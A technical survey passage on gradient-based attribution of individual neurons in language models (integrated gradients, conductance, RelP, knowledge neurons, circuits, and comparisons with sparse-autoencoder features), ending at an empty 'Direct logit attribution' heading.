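Sundararajan and colleagues compared the two rankings by removing each ranking's top 10% of pixels from 150 images. The classifier's scores fell further with integrated gradients than with plain gradients. They caution that images with missing pixels look unnatural, which could lower the scores by itself.

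### Scaling one neuron or a whole layer

Integrated gradients assign credit to the inputs of a function, and there is more than one way to adapt them to neurons inside a network. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, adapted them to look for neurons that express a fact in BERT. Their published formula scales one neuron from zero to its actual value and integrates the slope of the correct answer's probability $P$:

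$$\text{Attr}(a_i) = a_i \int_0^1 P'(\alpha a_i)\, d\alpha$$

With the substitution $u = \alpha a_i$, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$\text{Attr}(a_i) = \int_0^{a_i} P'(u)\, du = P(a_i) - P(0)$$

This is the fall in probability under zero ablation. The result is exact even if the model's response is strongly curved, as long as the other neurons in the layer keep their actual values and the later layers respond normally. In that case, integrating is unnecessary, because the normal run and one run with the neuron at zero give the exact answer, while 20 gradients per neuron give only an approximation. The score also has the same weaknesses as zero ablation, including its failure to detect redundant neurons.

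Scaling the whole layer together produces a different score:

$$\text{Attr}_{\text{layer}}(a_i) = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a_1, \dots, \alpha a_N)\, d\alpha$$

Each neuron's slope is now computed with the other neurons scaled down too. Twenty steps cover the entire layer, and the scores add up to the fall in probability when all the layer's neurons are set to zero.

Two small functions show how the scores can differ. In both, neurons $a$ and $b$ each have an activation of 1 and the output is 1. The first function requires both neurons to produce this output, while the second requires only either one.

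| Output | Zero ablation of $a$ | Gradient times activation | Only $a$ scaled | Both scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Scaling both neurons divides the output equally between them in either case. This credits redundant neurons that single ablations miss, but the score no longer predicts the effect of removing one neuron.

Dai and colleagues' reported running time is hard to reconcile with their formula. They took 13.3 seconds on average to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so scaling each one separately in 20 steps would take 6.6 million gradient computations, or about 500,000 a second, far more than their V100 graphics processors could do. Scaling one layer at a time would take 2,160 computations, or about 160 a second, which those processors could easily do. Their software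 therefore almost certainly scaled many neurons together, most likely a layer at a time. If so, their scores did not equal the effects of zero ablation.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* has a similar mismatch. In the main text and the appendix, Arora and colleagues define "IG-activations" by moving a single node from its value on a contrasting input to its value on the original. Taken literally, this score would equal the effect of activation patching. However, they say that it takes 10 backward passes, compared with one for RelP, which covers every neuron in that pass. The comparison only makes sense if the 10 passes also cover many neurons at once.

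### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, kept the path in the network's inputs and calculated how much of the attribution flows through each hidden unit. They called this conductance and tested it on an image classifier and a sentiment classifier for reviews.

In its original form, conductance requires the derivative of each neuron with respect to every input, which takes a lot of computation and memory. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the total over all inputs simplifies. The input derivatives combine into the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes along the path:

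$$\text{Cond}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{d a_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_k \left(a_i^{(k)} - a_i^{(k-1)}\right)$$

The researcher runs the model on $n$ inputs along the path. At each step, they multiply the neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step. The same $n$ backward passes give the gradients for every neuron in every layer. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies this version to cross-encoders, search models that read a query and a document together.

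A more recent method, IG-inputs, looks almost the same, but it averages the gradient over the path before multiplying by the neuron's total change in activation. Arora and colleagues note that this approximates conductance reasonably well if the activation changes at a steady rate.

IG-inputs and conductance can differ greatly if a neuron's activation doesn't change at a constant rate along the path. Suppose a neuron stays at zero for the first 80% of the path and then rises to 2. Its gradient is 1 during the first 80% and 0.1 afterwards. IG-inputs gives $2 \times (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1) = 1.64$, because it averages the gradient over the whole path. Conductance uses the gradient only while the activation is changing, so it gives $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$.

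Conductance can be nonzero for a neuron whose activation is the same at both ends of the path, if the activation rises and falls in between while the gradient changes. Patching that neuron would have no effect, so conductance does not estimate the effect of patching.

On text, both methods also run the model on points between word embeddings. A point halfway between the embeddings of "parents" and "parent" doesn't correspond to any word, so the scores depend partly on how the model handles inputs it never normally receives. In a transformer, the conductances of one layer's feed-forward neurons don't add up to the whole change in the output, because part of the signal bypasses the layer through the residual stream.

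### RelP

RelP uses a single backward pass but changes the rules for computing it. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time as Jafari and colleagues (2025) and took the name RelP from them. The method derives from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which has a rule for each type of operation. CRANE also uses LRP.

The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, RelP treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants, fixed at their values for the current input:

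| Operation | Formula | Frozen part |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream | $x_j / \sqrt{\epsilon + \text{mean}(x^2)}$ | the denominator |
| SiLU, used in the gate | $z \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$ | the fraction |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk}\,\text{value}_k$ | the attention weights $A_{qk}$ |

The SiLU rule avoids one kind of saturation. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at $z = -1.28$, where its true slope is zero, so the ordinary gradient assigns no credit to the input. The rule freezes the fraction at 0.218, which makes the slope 0.218, and multiplying that by −1.28 gives the actual output, −0.28.

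Normalisation causes a more serious problem for the ordinary gradient. Doubling the whole residual stream before the final RMSNorm has almost no effect on the logits, because the denominator doubles too, so the slope in that direction is close to zero. Multiplying the gradient by each component's contribution to the final residual stream and adding up the results therefore gives a total close to zero, even when the logit difference is large. Freezing the denominator makes the total equal the logit difference.

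The gated feed-forward layer needs one more rule. With the SiLU fraction frozen at $s$, the activation of a neuron is

$$h(x) = s\,(g_i \cdot x)(k_i \cdot x)$$

Doubling $x$ quadruples this product. Multiplying its gradient by $x$ and applying the product rule gives

$$x \cdot \nabla h = s\,(g_i \cdot x)(k_i \cdot x) + s\,(g_i \cdot x)(k_i \cdot x) = 2h$$

This is twice the neuron's activation. Without a correction, every gated layer on a path would double the attribution, so five of them would multiply it by 32. The half rule halves the gradient at each gated layer's product. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP then satisfies completeness with a zero baseline, without numerical integration.

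The final score has the same form as attribution patching, with the gradient taken from the modified backward pass:

$$\text{RelP}_i = (a_i - \tilde a_i)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{RelP}}}{\partial a_i}$$

With these rules, RelP no longer gives the true slope, so it can be wrong about small changes for which the ordinary gradient would be accurate. It also ignores any effect a neuron has through later attention weights, because it freezes them. The half rule can understate the effect of an ablation. If an earlier neuron affects only the gate, removing it changes the whole product, but RelP attributes only half of that effect to the neuron. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks that compute the same function can receive different LRP scores. For example, freezing $z$ instead of the fraction in SiLU would change RelP's attributions.

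| Method | Score for neuron $i$ | Baseline | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $\partial m/\partial a_i$ | none | 1 forward, 1 backward for all neurons |
| Gradient times activation | $a_i\,\partial m/\partial a_i$ | zero | 1 forward, 1 backward for all neurons |
| Attribution patching | $(a_i - \tilde a_i)\,\partial m/\partial a_i$ | activation on a contrasting input | 2 forward, 1 backward for all neurons |
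| Integrated gradients, one neuron scaled | $(a_i - \tilde a_i)$ times its average slope | zero or a contrasting input | $n$ forward, $n$ backward per neuron |
| Integrated gradients, layer scaled | the same, with the whole layer moving | zero or a contrasting input | $n$ forward, $n$ backward per layer |
| Conductance | slope times change in activation, summed over the path | a baseline input to the model | about $n$ forward, $n$ backward for all neurons |
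| RelP | $(a_i - \tilde a_i)\,\partial m_{\text{RelP}}/\partial a_i$ | zero or a contrasting input | 1 or 2 forward, 1 backward for all neurons |

### How far is a neuron's effect linear?

First-order estimates work well if the output changes linearly between the actual activation and its replacement. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) tested this in seven models. They gave each model factual prompts that it answered correctly, such as a question about the capital of Japan. They shifted the activations of random neurons by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct token after each shift.

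They counted a neuron as linear if, for shifts of up to 2, the correlation between the shift and the change in probability had an absolute value of at least 0.95. They tested 100 neurons on each of 1,000 prompts, or 200 prompts for the largest model.

| Model | Linear neurons |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 92.0% |
| BERT-large | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5% |
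| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 92.1% |

About half of the neurons raised the correct token's probability when their activations increased, and half lowered it. The correlations weakened for larger shifts. When Zhao and colleagues tested the 100 neurons with the steepest gradients on each prompt, 93.9% were still linear in Llama 2 7B and 87.6% in BERT-large. This suggests that the linearity is not just a result of most random neurons having little effect.

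However, a relationship with a correlation of 0.95 can still be quite curved. If a quantity grows with the square of the activation, its correlation with the activation over a range starting at zero is 0.97, so it would pass the test. But its slope at the end of the range is twice the average slope, so gradient times activation would overestimate the effect of ablation by a factor of two. Zero-ablating a neuron with an activation of 6 would also be a larger change than the linearity test covers.

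Changing several neurons at once makes the estimates less reliable. Zhao and colleagues added up the predicted effects of up to 4,096 neurons and compared the totals with the measured changes. For shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation stayed at 0.7 or above in both BERT-base and Llama 2 7B. For shifts of up to 2, it fell further in Llama but stayed above 0.5. So interactions between neurons matter even when each neuron's effect is close to linear.

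Zhao and colleagues call the slope of the straight line through these measurements the neuron empirical gradient. Its size closely matched that of the gradient from an ordinary backward pass, with an average correlation of 0.961 across the models, but its sign often differed. With signs included, the average correlation was −0.429. They corrected for this by reversing the backward-pass gradient's sign for neurons with negative activations, a method they call NeurGrad. In Llama 2 7B, this raised the correlation with the measured slopes from 0.30 to 0.81. NeurGrad took barely longer than computing the gradient alone, about 0.16 seconds per run compared with 19 seconds for integrated gradients.

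This correction is puzzling because a gradient already has the right sign for a small increase in activation. Perhaps a positive shift in the experiment moved each activation further from zero. For a negative activation, that would be a decrease, so reversing the gradient's sign would be correct. Researchers who want to predict the effect of adding to or subtracting from an activation should check the sign before using NeurGrad.

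Integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.54 with the measured slopes in the same model. In their usual form, they multiply an average slope by the activation, so they would differ from the slope even if the integral were computed exactly. The correlation therefore doesn't show that they estimate the effect of ablation poorly.

### The impossibility theorem

Completeness can make attribution scores seem more informative than they are. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether such scores can reveal how a model would respond if one feature changed slightly, for example whether the output would rise or fall. Their theorem applies to any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method $\Phi$ is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline:

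$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

Here $X$ is drawn from a baseline distribution, which may be a single input. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives feature $j$ the same score for $f$ as for $f_j$ alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over different sets of the other features.

A neuron's score can satisfy completeness without showing what would happen if a researcher strengthened the neuron. Suppose the output depends on a single neuron, whose activation is 3 and whose baseline is 0. In one model, the output equals the activation. In another, the output rises by 2 per unit until the activation reaches 2, then falls by 1 per unit. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 3 at the actual activation, so completeness gives the neuron a score of 3 in both models. This score is correct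 for zero ablation, but raising the activation slightly would raise the output in the first model and lower it in the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution scores and must decide which of two behaviours the model has, such as rising or falling. The test's specificity is the probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first when the second is true. Both are worst-case values over all models in the class. Ignoring the scores and rejecting the first behaviour at random with probability $q$ gives a specificity of $1 - q$ and a sensitivity of $q$, which add up to 1. Under the theorem, no test based only on complete and linear attributions can achieve a sum greater than 1.

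The theorem depends on two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must have some probability outside the region of interest. A zero baseline does so if the neuron's activation is far enough from zero. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave the same near the input but have many different piecewise linear behaviours further away. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy this. The proof works by changing the model away from the input until the attribution takes whatever value is needed.

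These conditions still allow several uses of gradients. Most attribution methods are accurate for linear models, where the slope is the same everywhere. The plain gradient correctly describes infinitesimal changes, but integrated gradients can fail even for these because they also depend on the model's behaviour near the baseline. The theorem also doesn't affect the identity with zero ablation, which concerns the change from the baseline to the actual activation.

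A worst-case result also doesn't show that integrated gradients will mislead a researcher about a particular trained model, because they could still work well on the networks people use. But Bilodeau and colleagues found failures on average too, in a theoretical analysis of random polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets of images and tables.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their method, which learns the scores through training. At each step, the method chooses a random number of components to keep, mixes the values of the others with their values from a contrasting input, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour. The scores only rank the components, so they don't have to add up to the output. The training also directly optimises the result of an intervention, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. After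 only one training step, however, the scores are in expectation a weighted form of integrated gradients.

Bilodeau and colleagues' simplest recommendation is to run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. For neurons, a gradient method can first reduce hundreds of thousands of candidates to perhaps 100. Testing each at five activation values then takes 500 forward passes per prompt and shows directly whether the output rises, falls or levels off.

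## What have gradient scores found in language models?

Researchers have used gradient scores to look for the neurons a model uses for single facts, grammatical rules and families of tasks. They score every feed-forward neuron, keep those with the highest scores, and then change them to see whether the prediction changes. In some studies, the researchers choose in advance how many neurons to keep, so their counts are little evidence of how many the model needs.

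### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons in BERT that express a fact, which they called knowledge neurons. BERT fills in blanks, so they gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and used integrated gradients to score each neuron's contribution to the probability of "Dublin". The prompts came from the ParaRel dataset and covered 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as "capital" and "place of birth", with about nine wordings of each relation.

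For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that most of the fact's prompts had in common, reasoning that different wordings share the fact but not the incidental grammar and vocabulary. They first set the required share at 70% of prompts, then adjusted it until the average for each relation was between two and five neurons per fact. The overall average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore mostly a product of the procedure.

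For comparison, they ran the same selection with a neuron's activation as its score.

| | Integrated gradients | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
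| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Ranking neurons by activation mostly found ones that are active regardless of the fact, and changing them made little difference. The changes in probability are relative, so a 29% fall lowers an answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.57.

The fall in probability is partly a result of how the neurons were selected, because integrated gradients with a zero baseline are meant to pick neurons whose removal lowers it. Doubling the activations is a more independent test because it takes the neurons outside the range the score covers.

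Dai and colleagues also measured the activation of knowledge neurons on sentences collected from the web. The average was 0.485 on sentences that contained both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the first. However, the researchers blanked out the answer in the first group and a random word in the second, so a neuron that promotes city names in general would also be more active in the first group. The sentences that most activated the Dublin neurons called Dublin "the capital and largest city", while one of the sentences that activated them least called it an iconic destination, so the neurons may partly respond to the word "capital".

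They then tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output vectors. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer, $e_{\text{old}}$, and added eight times the embedding of the new one:

$$v_i' = v_i - e_{\text{old}} + 8\,e_{\text{new}}$$

The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and the old answer stopped being the top prediction in 48.5%. Editing random neurons instead gave 0% and 4.7%. This shows that the chosen neurons are active when BERT fills in that blank and can deliver a new answer there. It doesn't show that they held the old answer, because any neuron reliably active at the blank would deliver the new embedding. Editing the neurons with the highest activations would have been a better control than editing random ones.

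In a last test, they tried to erase whole relations by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives the correct words lower probability. Erasing "place of birth" raised perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996 for that relation and by 1.1% for others. Erasing "country of citizenship" was less effective, raising perplexity by 36.7% for that relation and 4.2% for others.

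### The same procedure finds grammar neurons

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammar. They studied how BERT chooses between singular determiners ("this", "that") and plural ones ("these", "those") before a noun. They put each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun into 1,000 sentences and searched for the neurons that these sentences had in common.

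One neuron in BERT's tenth layer appeared for every combination with "these" or "those". Another, in the eleventh layer, appeared for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Neither appeared for determiners of the other grammatical number. The grammar neurons were in the upper layers, like the factual neurons, and were about as consistent across prompts.

This undermines the filter that was supposed to remove grammatical neurons. The filter removes only what differs between prompts, and all the prompts for a fact have the same answer. A neuron that promotes singular nouns or city names could pass the filter for "Dublin" without having anything to do with Ireland.

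Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words that were not used to find it, such as "two", "both" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular ones. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which appears more often with plural nouns but can precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects word co-occurrence rather than a rule of grammar.

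The changes rarely altered BERT's choice. On the test where suppression had the largest effect, BERT's preference for the correct form fell from 100% of cases to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023) on other models, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

They also argue that a model that has learned a new fact should apply it consistently. They tested this with ROME, which edits a feed-forward weight matrix rather than selected neurons. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression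 patterns" rather than knowledge.

### Expressing a fact and storing it

Some of these objections weaken the original claim more than others. Finding grammar neurons with the same method doesn't show that the factual neurons are spurious, because the model may use one mechanism for both grammar and facts, as Niu and colleagues suggest. The small number of changed predictions doesn't contradict Dai and colleagues' measurements either, because an answer can lose 29% of its probability and remain the model's top prediction.

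The objections count against the idea that the model keeps a fact only in a handful of neurons. If it did, removing them should usually change the answer. The ROME results concern whole matrices, but they show that changing the output for one wording can leave closely related statements unchanged. Dai and colleagues' interventions tested whether knowledge neurons help express a fact, and the evidence supports that claim. The interventions don't establish the stronger claim that these neurons store the fact.

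Later researchers kept the approach but tried to select neurons more reliably. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that express the same fact in several languages. They objected to earlier multilingual work that used one prompt per language, since models can answer differently when a question is reworded. For baselines, they replaced one word at a time with a marker for masked or ended text and recorded the activations. They rejected a baseline of zero, arguing that a neuron with zero activation can still carry information.

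Cao and colleagues' dataset has more than 170,000 queries about 7,849 facts in seven languages. Their method accounts for how much a neuron's score varies between wordings and languages. They report that suppressing or amplifying the selected neurons affects the model's answers about a fact in various languages, and that one edit can change the answers in all of them. This makes it less likely that the neurons merely track combinations of English words, although many names look alike across languages. Niu and colleagues used a different test, based on reversed statements.

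Schwettmann and colleagues' *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* reports a similar result for images. Changing certain neurons removes concepts from captions, which shows that these neurons, like knowledge neurons, help express those concepts. Because the transformer had learned from text alone, the neurons more plausibly connect the image to concepts it had already learned than store knowledge about pictures.

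### A grammar circuit of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues approached the size question differently, by finding out how many neurons were enough to reproduce a behaviour. In the test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B described earlier, they kept only the highest-scoring units and averaged the rest. If $m$ is the logit difference between the two verbs, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

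$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit at its average. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the whole model, 0.2 with everything averaged and 2.9 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 2.7/2.8, or 0.96.

They also ran the opposite test, averaging the circuit and keeping everything else. If that leaves a logit difference of 0.3, the score is 0.1/2.8, or 0.04. A low score means the units outside the circuit cannot produce the behaviour by themselves, so the test would reveal backup units missing from the circuit. Arora and colleagues call this score completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores.

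With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden activations were much smaller than circuits of layer outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests. That is 0.04% of the model's 458,752 neurons, even if each neuron is counted once rather than at every token position. RelP only slightly improved circuits of features from feed-forward outputs, and did not improve circuits of features from the residual stream.

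The comparison with features, if anything, favored the autoencoders. An autoencoder reconstructs the model's internal vectors imperfectly, and Arora and colleagues allowed the circuit to include the reconstruction error as an extra node, which can carry information that none of the features explains. A circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model.

Most behaviours of interest don't come with paired inputs like "The parents" and "The parent". Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the search with only the original sentences and a zero baseline. Hidden activations again gave much smaller circuits than other parts of the model, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. This shows that the method can work without pairs, but the sentences still came from the same templates, so the experiment didn't test it on ordinary text.

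To study how important neurons influence one another, Arora and colleagues scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, holding the feed-forward layers in between fixed so that each score measured a direct effect. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness, so a circuit with few neurons can still be far too complicated to read as a diagram.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

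Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", a model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues had found evidence of this step in another model in 2025. They used cross-layer transcoders, which replace the feed-forward layers with learned features.

Arora and colleagues used RelP to score each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. They kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total and excluded 12 by hand, which left 257. Each neuron already had a description written by a language model. They picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

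| Group | Neurons | Example of what they respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | capitals, in English or several languages |
| State | 6 | "state" and statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | places in Texas, including Houston |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | phrases that lead up to the name of a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction in ways that fitted their supposed roles. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capital of another state. The sixth, the "state" group, never changed the top prediction. Its neurons may have a backup, or their descriptions may be misleading, but the test can't show which.

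The six groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found, which Arora and colleagues consider striking because the model and units were different. The match is less surprising given that Arora and colleagues chose 23 of 257 neurons by hand, knowing those categories. They also chose the factor by which to multiply each group's activations from a wide range, and a factor of −4 can put the model in a state it would never reach in normal use. The scoring uses the sum of the top five logits. A neuron that raises all logits equally would increase this sum without changing any probability, so some of the 257 neurons may have no effect on the answer.

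A test of one neuron gives stronger evidence, because it scaled the activation over a narrower range and the result held across many questions. The neuron is in layer 23, belongs to the "say a capital" group, and has a description about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions in their dataset. On most questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Changing a single neuron can therefore sometimes change the answer, which suppressing Niu and colleagues' grammar neurons rarely did.

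### Neurons or learned features?

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about neurons, arguing that sparse-autoencoder features have a stronger influence on facts than neurons and are easier to interpret. They compared neurons with features from the hidden activations and from two points in the residual stream, using ParaRel facts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

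Removing the selected features from the residual stream after the feed-forward layers lowered the correct answer's probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as removing the selected neurons. Removing just the strongest feature lowered it by about 60%, three times the effect of the top neuron. Arora and colleagues' complaint that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons doesn't apply here, because Chen and colleagues used hidden units. But the two studies asked different questions:

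| | Arora and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | subject-verb agreement | recalling facts |
| How they chose neurons | integrated gradients or RelP | integrated gradients |
| How they chose features | integrated gradients or RelP | highest activation |
| Intervention | keep the chosen units, average the rest | set the chosen units to zero |
| Measure | logit difference that remains | relative fall in probability |

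A small set of neurons can be enough to produce a behaviour even if removing a few features does more damage than removing a few neurons. The results would conflict only if both studies had used the same task and intervention.

Chen and colleagues' procedure also favours features. To remove a feature, they encoded the model's internal vector as features, set the chosen ones to zero, reconstructed the vector and put it back into the model. The reconstruction is imperfect even with no feature removed, so some of the fall in probability comes from reconstruction error. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.60 normally, 0.45 after reconstruction alone and 0.20 after the feature is removed. Their measure would give a fall of 67%, although the feature accounts for only 25 of the 40 percentage points. Comparing the second and third values would separate the two effects.

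The neurons were also at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues scored them against a baseline made from end-of-text markers but tested them by setting them to zero. A neuron that matters relative to one baseline may not matter relative to the other. The location of the features explains less of the gap. A feature in the residual stream can include information from all earlier layers, but features from the hidden activations still had a much larger effect than neurons.

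In the interpretability test, GPT-4o mini received three facts that strongly activated a unit and predicted the unit's activation on six more. The correlation between predicted and real activations was about 0.6 for residual-stream features, four times the value for neurons. Six facts are a very rough test of any one unit, but the averages over many units differ clearly. The autoencoder's training also encourages features to be inactive most of the time, which makes it easier to describe when they fire.

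In the most practical comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the models on 1,500 invented pieces of private information, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase this information by setting weights to zero.

| After erasure | Using features | Using neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to give the private fact | about 0.80 | about 0.65 |
| Fails when the question is reworded | about 0.70 | about 0.25 |
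| Still answers unrelated questions correctly | about 0.70 | about 0.20 |

This test changed the model's own weights, so reconstruction error can't explain the result. However, the neuron method removed each selected neuron's whole output vector, while the feature method could remove individual numbers within it. Part of the feature method's advantage may therefore come from finer edits rather than better units. Features also require a trained autoencoder for every layer, whereas neurons are available in any model at any stage of training.

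### Neurons for whole families of tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues used attribution patching to test whether different kinds of reasoning depend on different neurons. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Research on humans links each domain to a different brain network, although many of the tasks have never been tested in brain studies.

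Each task consisted of pairs of questions with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues scored the neurons at the last token before the answer, added up the scores over all pairs and kept the top 0.1%, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. For two tasks with neuron sets $A$ and $B$, they measured overlap as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

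The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons per task, that is about 460 shared neurons within a domain and 120 across domains. Two random sets of this size would share only about two. Even if the concentration of important neurons in certain layers raises the overlap expected by chance, tasks in different domains share far more neurons than that.

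Attribution patching only estimates effects, so Han and colleagues also changed activations directly. They took the top neurons for one task. While the model worked on a second task, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the second task's alternative question.

| Domain | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
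| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All task pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The overall figure of 25.9% mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks from the same domain. Weighting the four domains equally would lower it to 19.1%. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the neurons for one task had only a modest effect on the others.

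Tasks in one domain also tend to resemble one another in vocabulary and format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Some of the shared neurons may therefore handle the template rather than the physics, just as question format may explain some of the transfer between hallucination probes. Han and colleagues report that neuron overlap contains information about the domains that similarity in meaning doesn't explain. The arithmetic tasks also help separate subject matter from format, because they include the same kinds of problem in symbols and in words.

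As another control, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that does no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed the division between language and everything else, but not the finer divisions between kinds of reasoning. They take this as evidence that the finer structure depends on being able to solve the tasks. But GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training, and gradient scores for a task that a model can't do may be little more than noise. Comparing models of the same size at different stages of training would be a better test.

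## What does a neuron write towards the output?

Vocabulary projection, which multiplies a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, requires no ablation or backward pass. But it captures only the neuron's direct effect, and some important neurons have almost no direct effect.

### Reading an output vector as a list of words

Let $u_w$ be the row of $W_U$ for token $w$. If we ignore the final normalisation, each unit of the neuron's activation adds $u_w \cdot v_i$ to the logit of $w$. Ranking all tokens by this product shows which ones the neuron favours.

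Geva, Caciularu and colleagues tested whether people can find patterns in such lists in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). In two picked examples from GPT-2, one neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another's included "which", "whose" and "whom". They also sampled ten neurons per layer from GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students in natural language processing read the top 30 tokens for each sampled neuron and noted any pattern shared by at least four tokens.

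| Vector projected | Tokens that fitted a pattern, GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron's output vector | 37% | 55% |
| Random vector with similar values | 16% | 23% |
| Whole feed-forward layer's output, not counting common words and punctuation | 12% | 20% |

The random vectors are an important control, because the students found patterns in them too. The last row supports studying neurons separately, since the sum of thousands of contributions is harder to interpret than the individual contributions. Geva and colleagues think their figures underestimate the share of meaningful tokens, because many tokens are word fragments that are hard to interpret without context.

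They also used the lists to change what GPT-2 writes. They picked ten neurons whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Activating ten other neurons, chosen by an automatic toxicity grader, lowered the share only to 52.7%, so the choice of neurons mattered. This shows that researchers can use the lists to predict what a neuron does when they activate it, though the neuron may have a different role when the model runs normally.

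### Direct logit attribution

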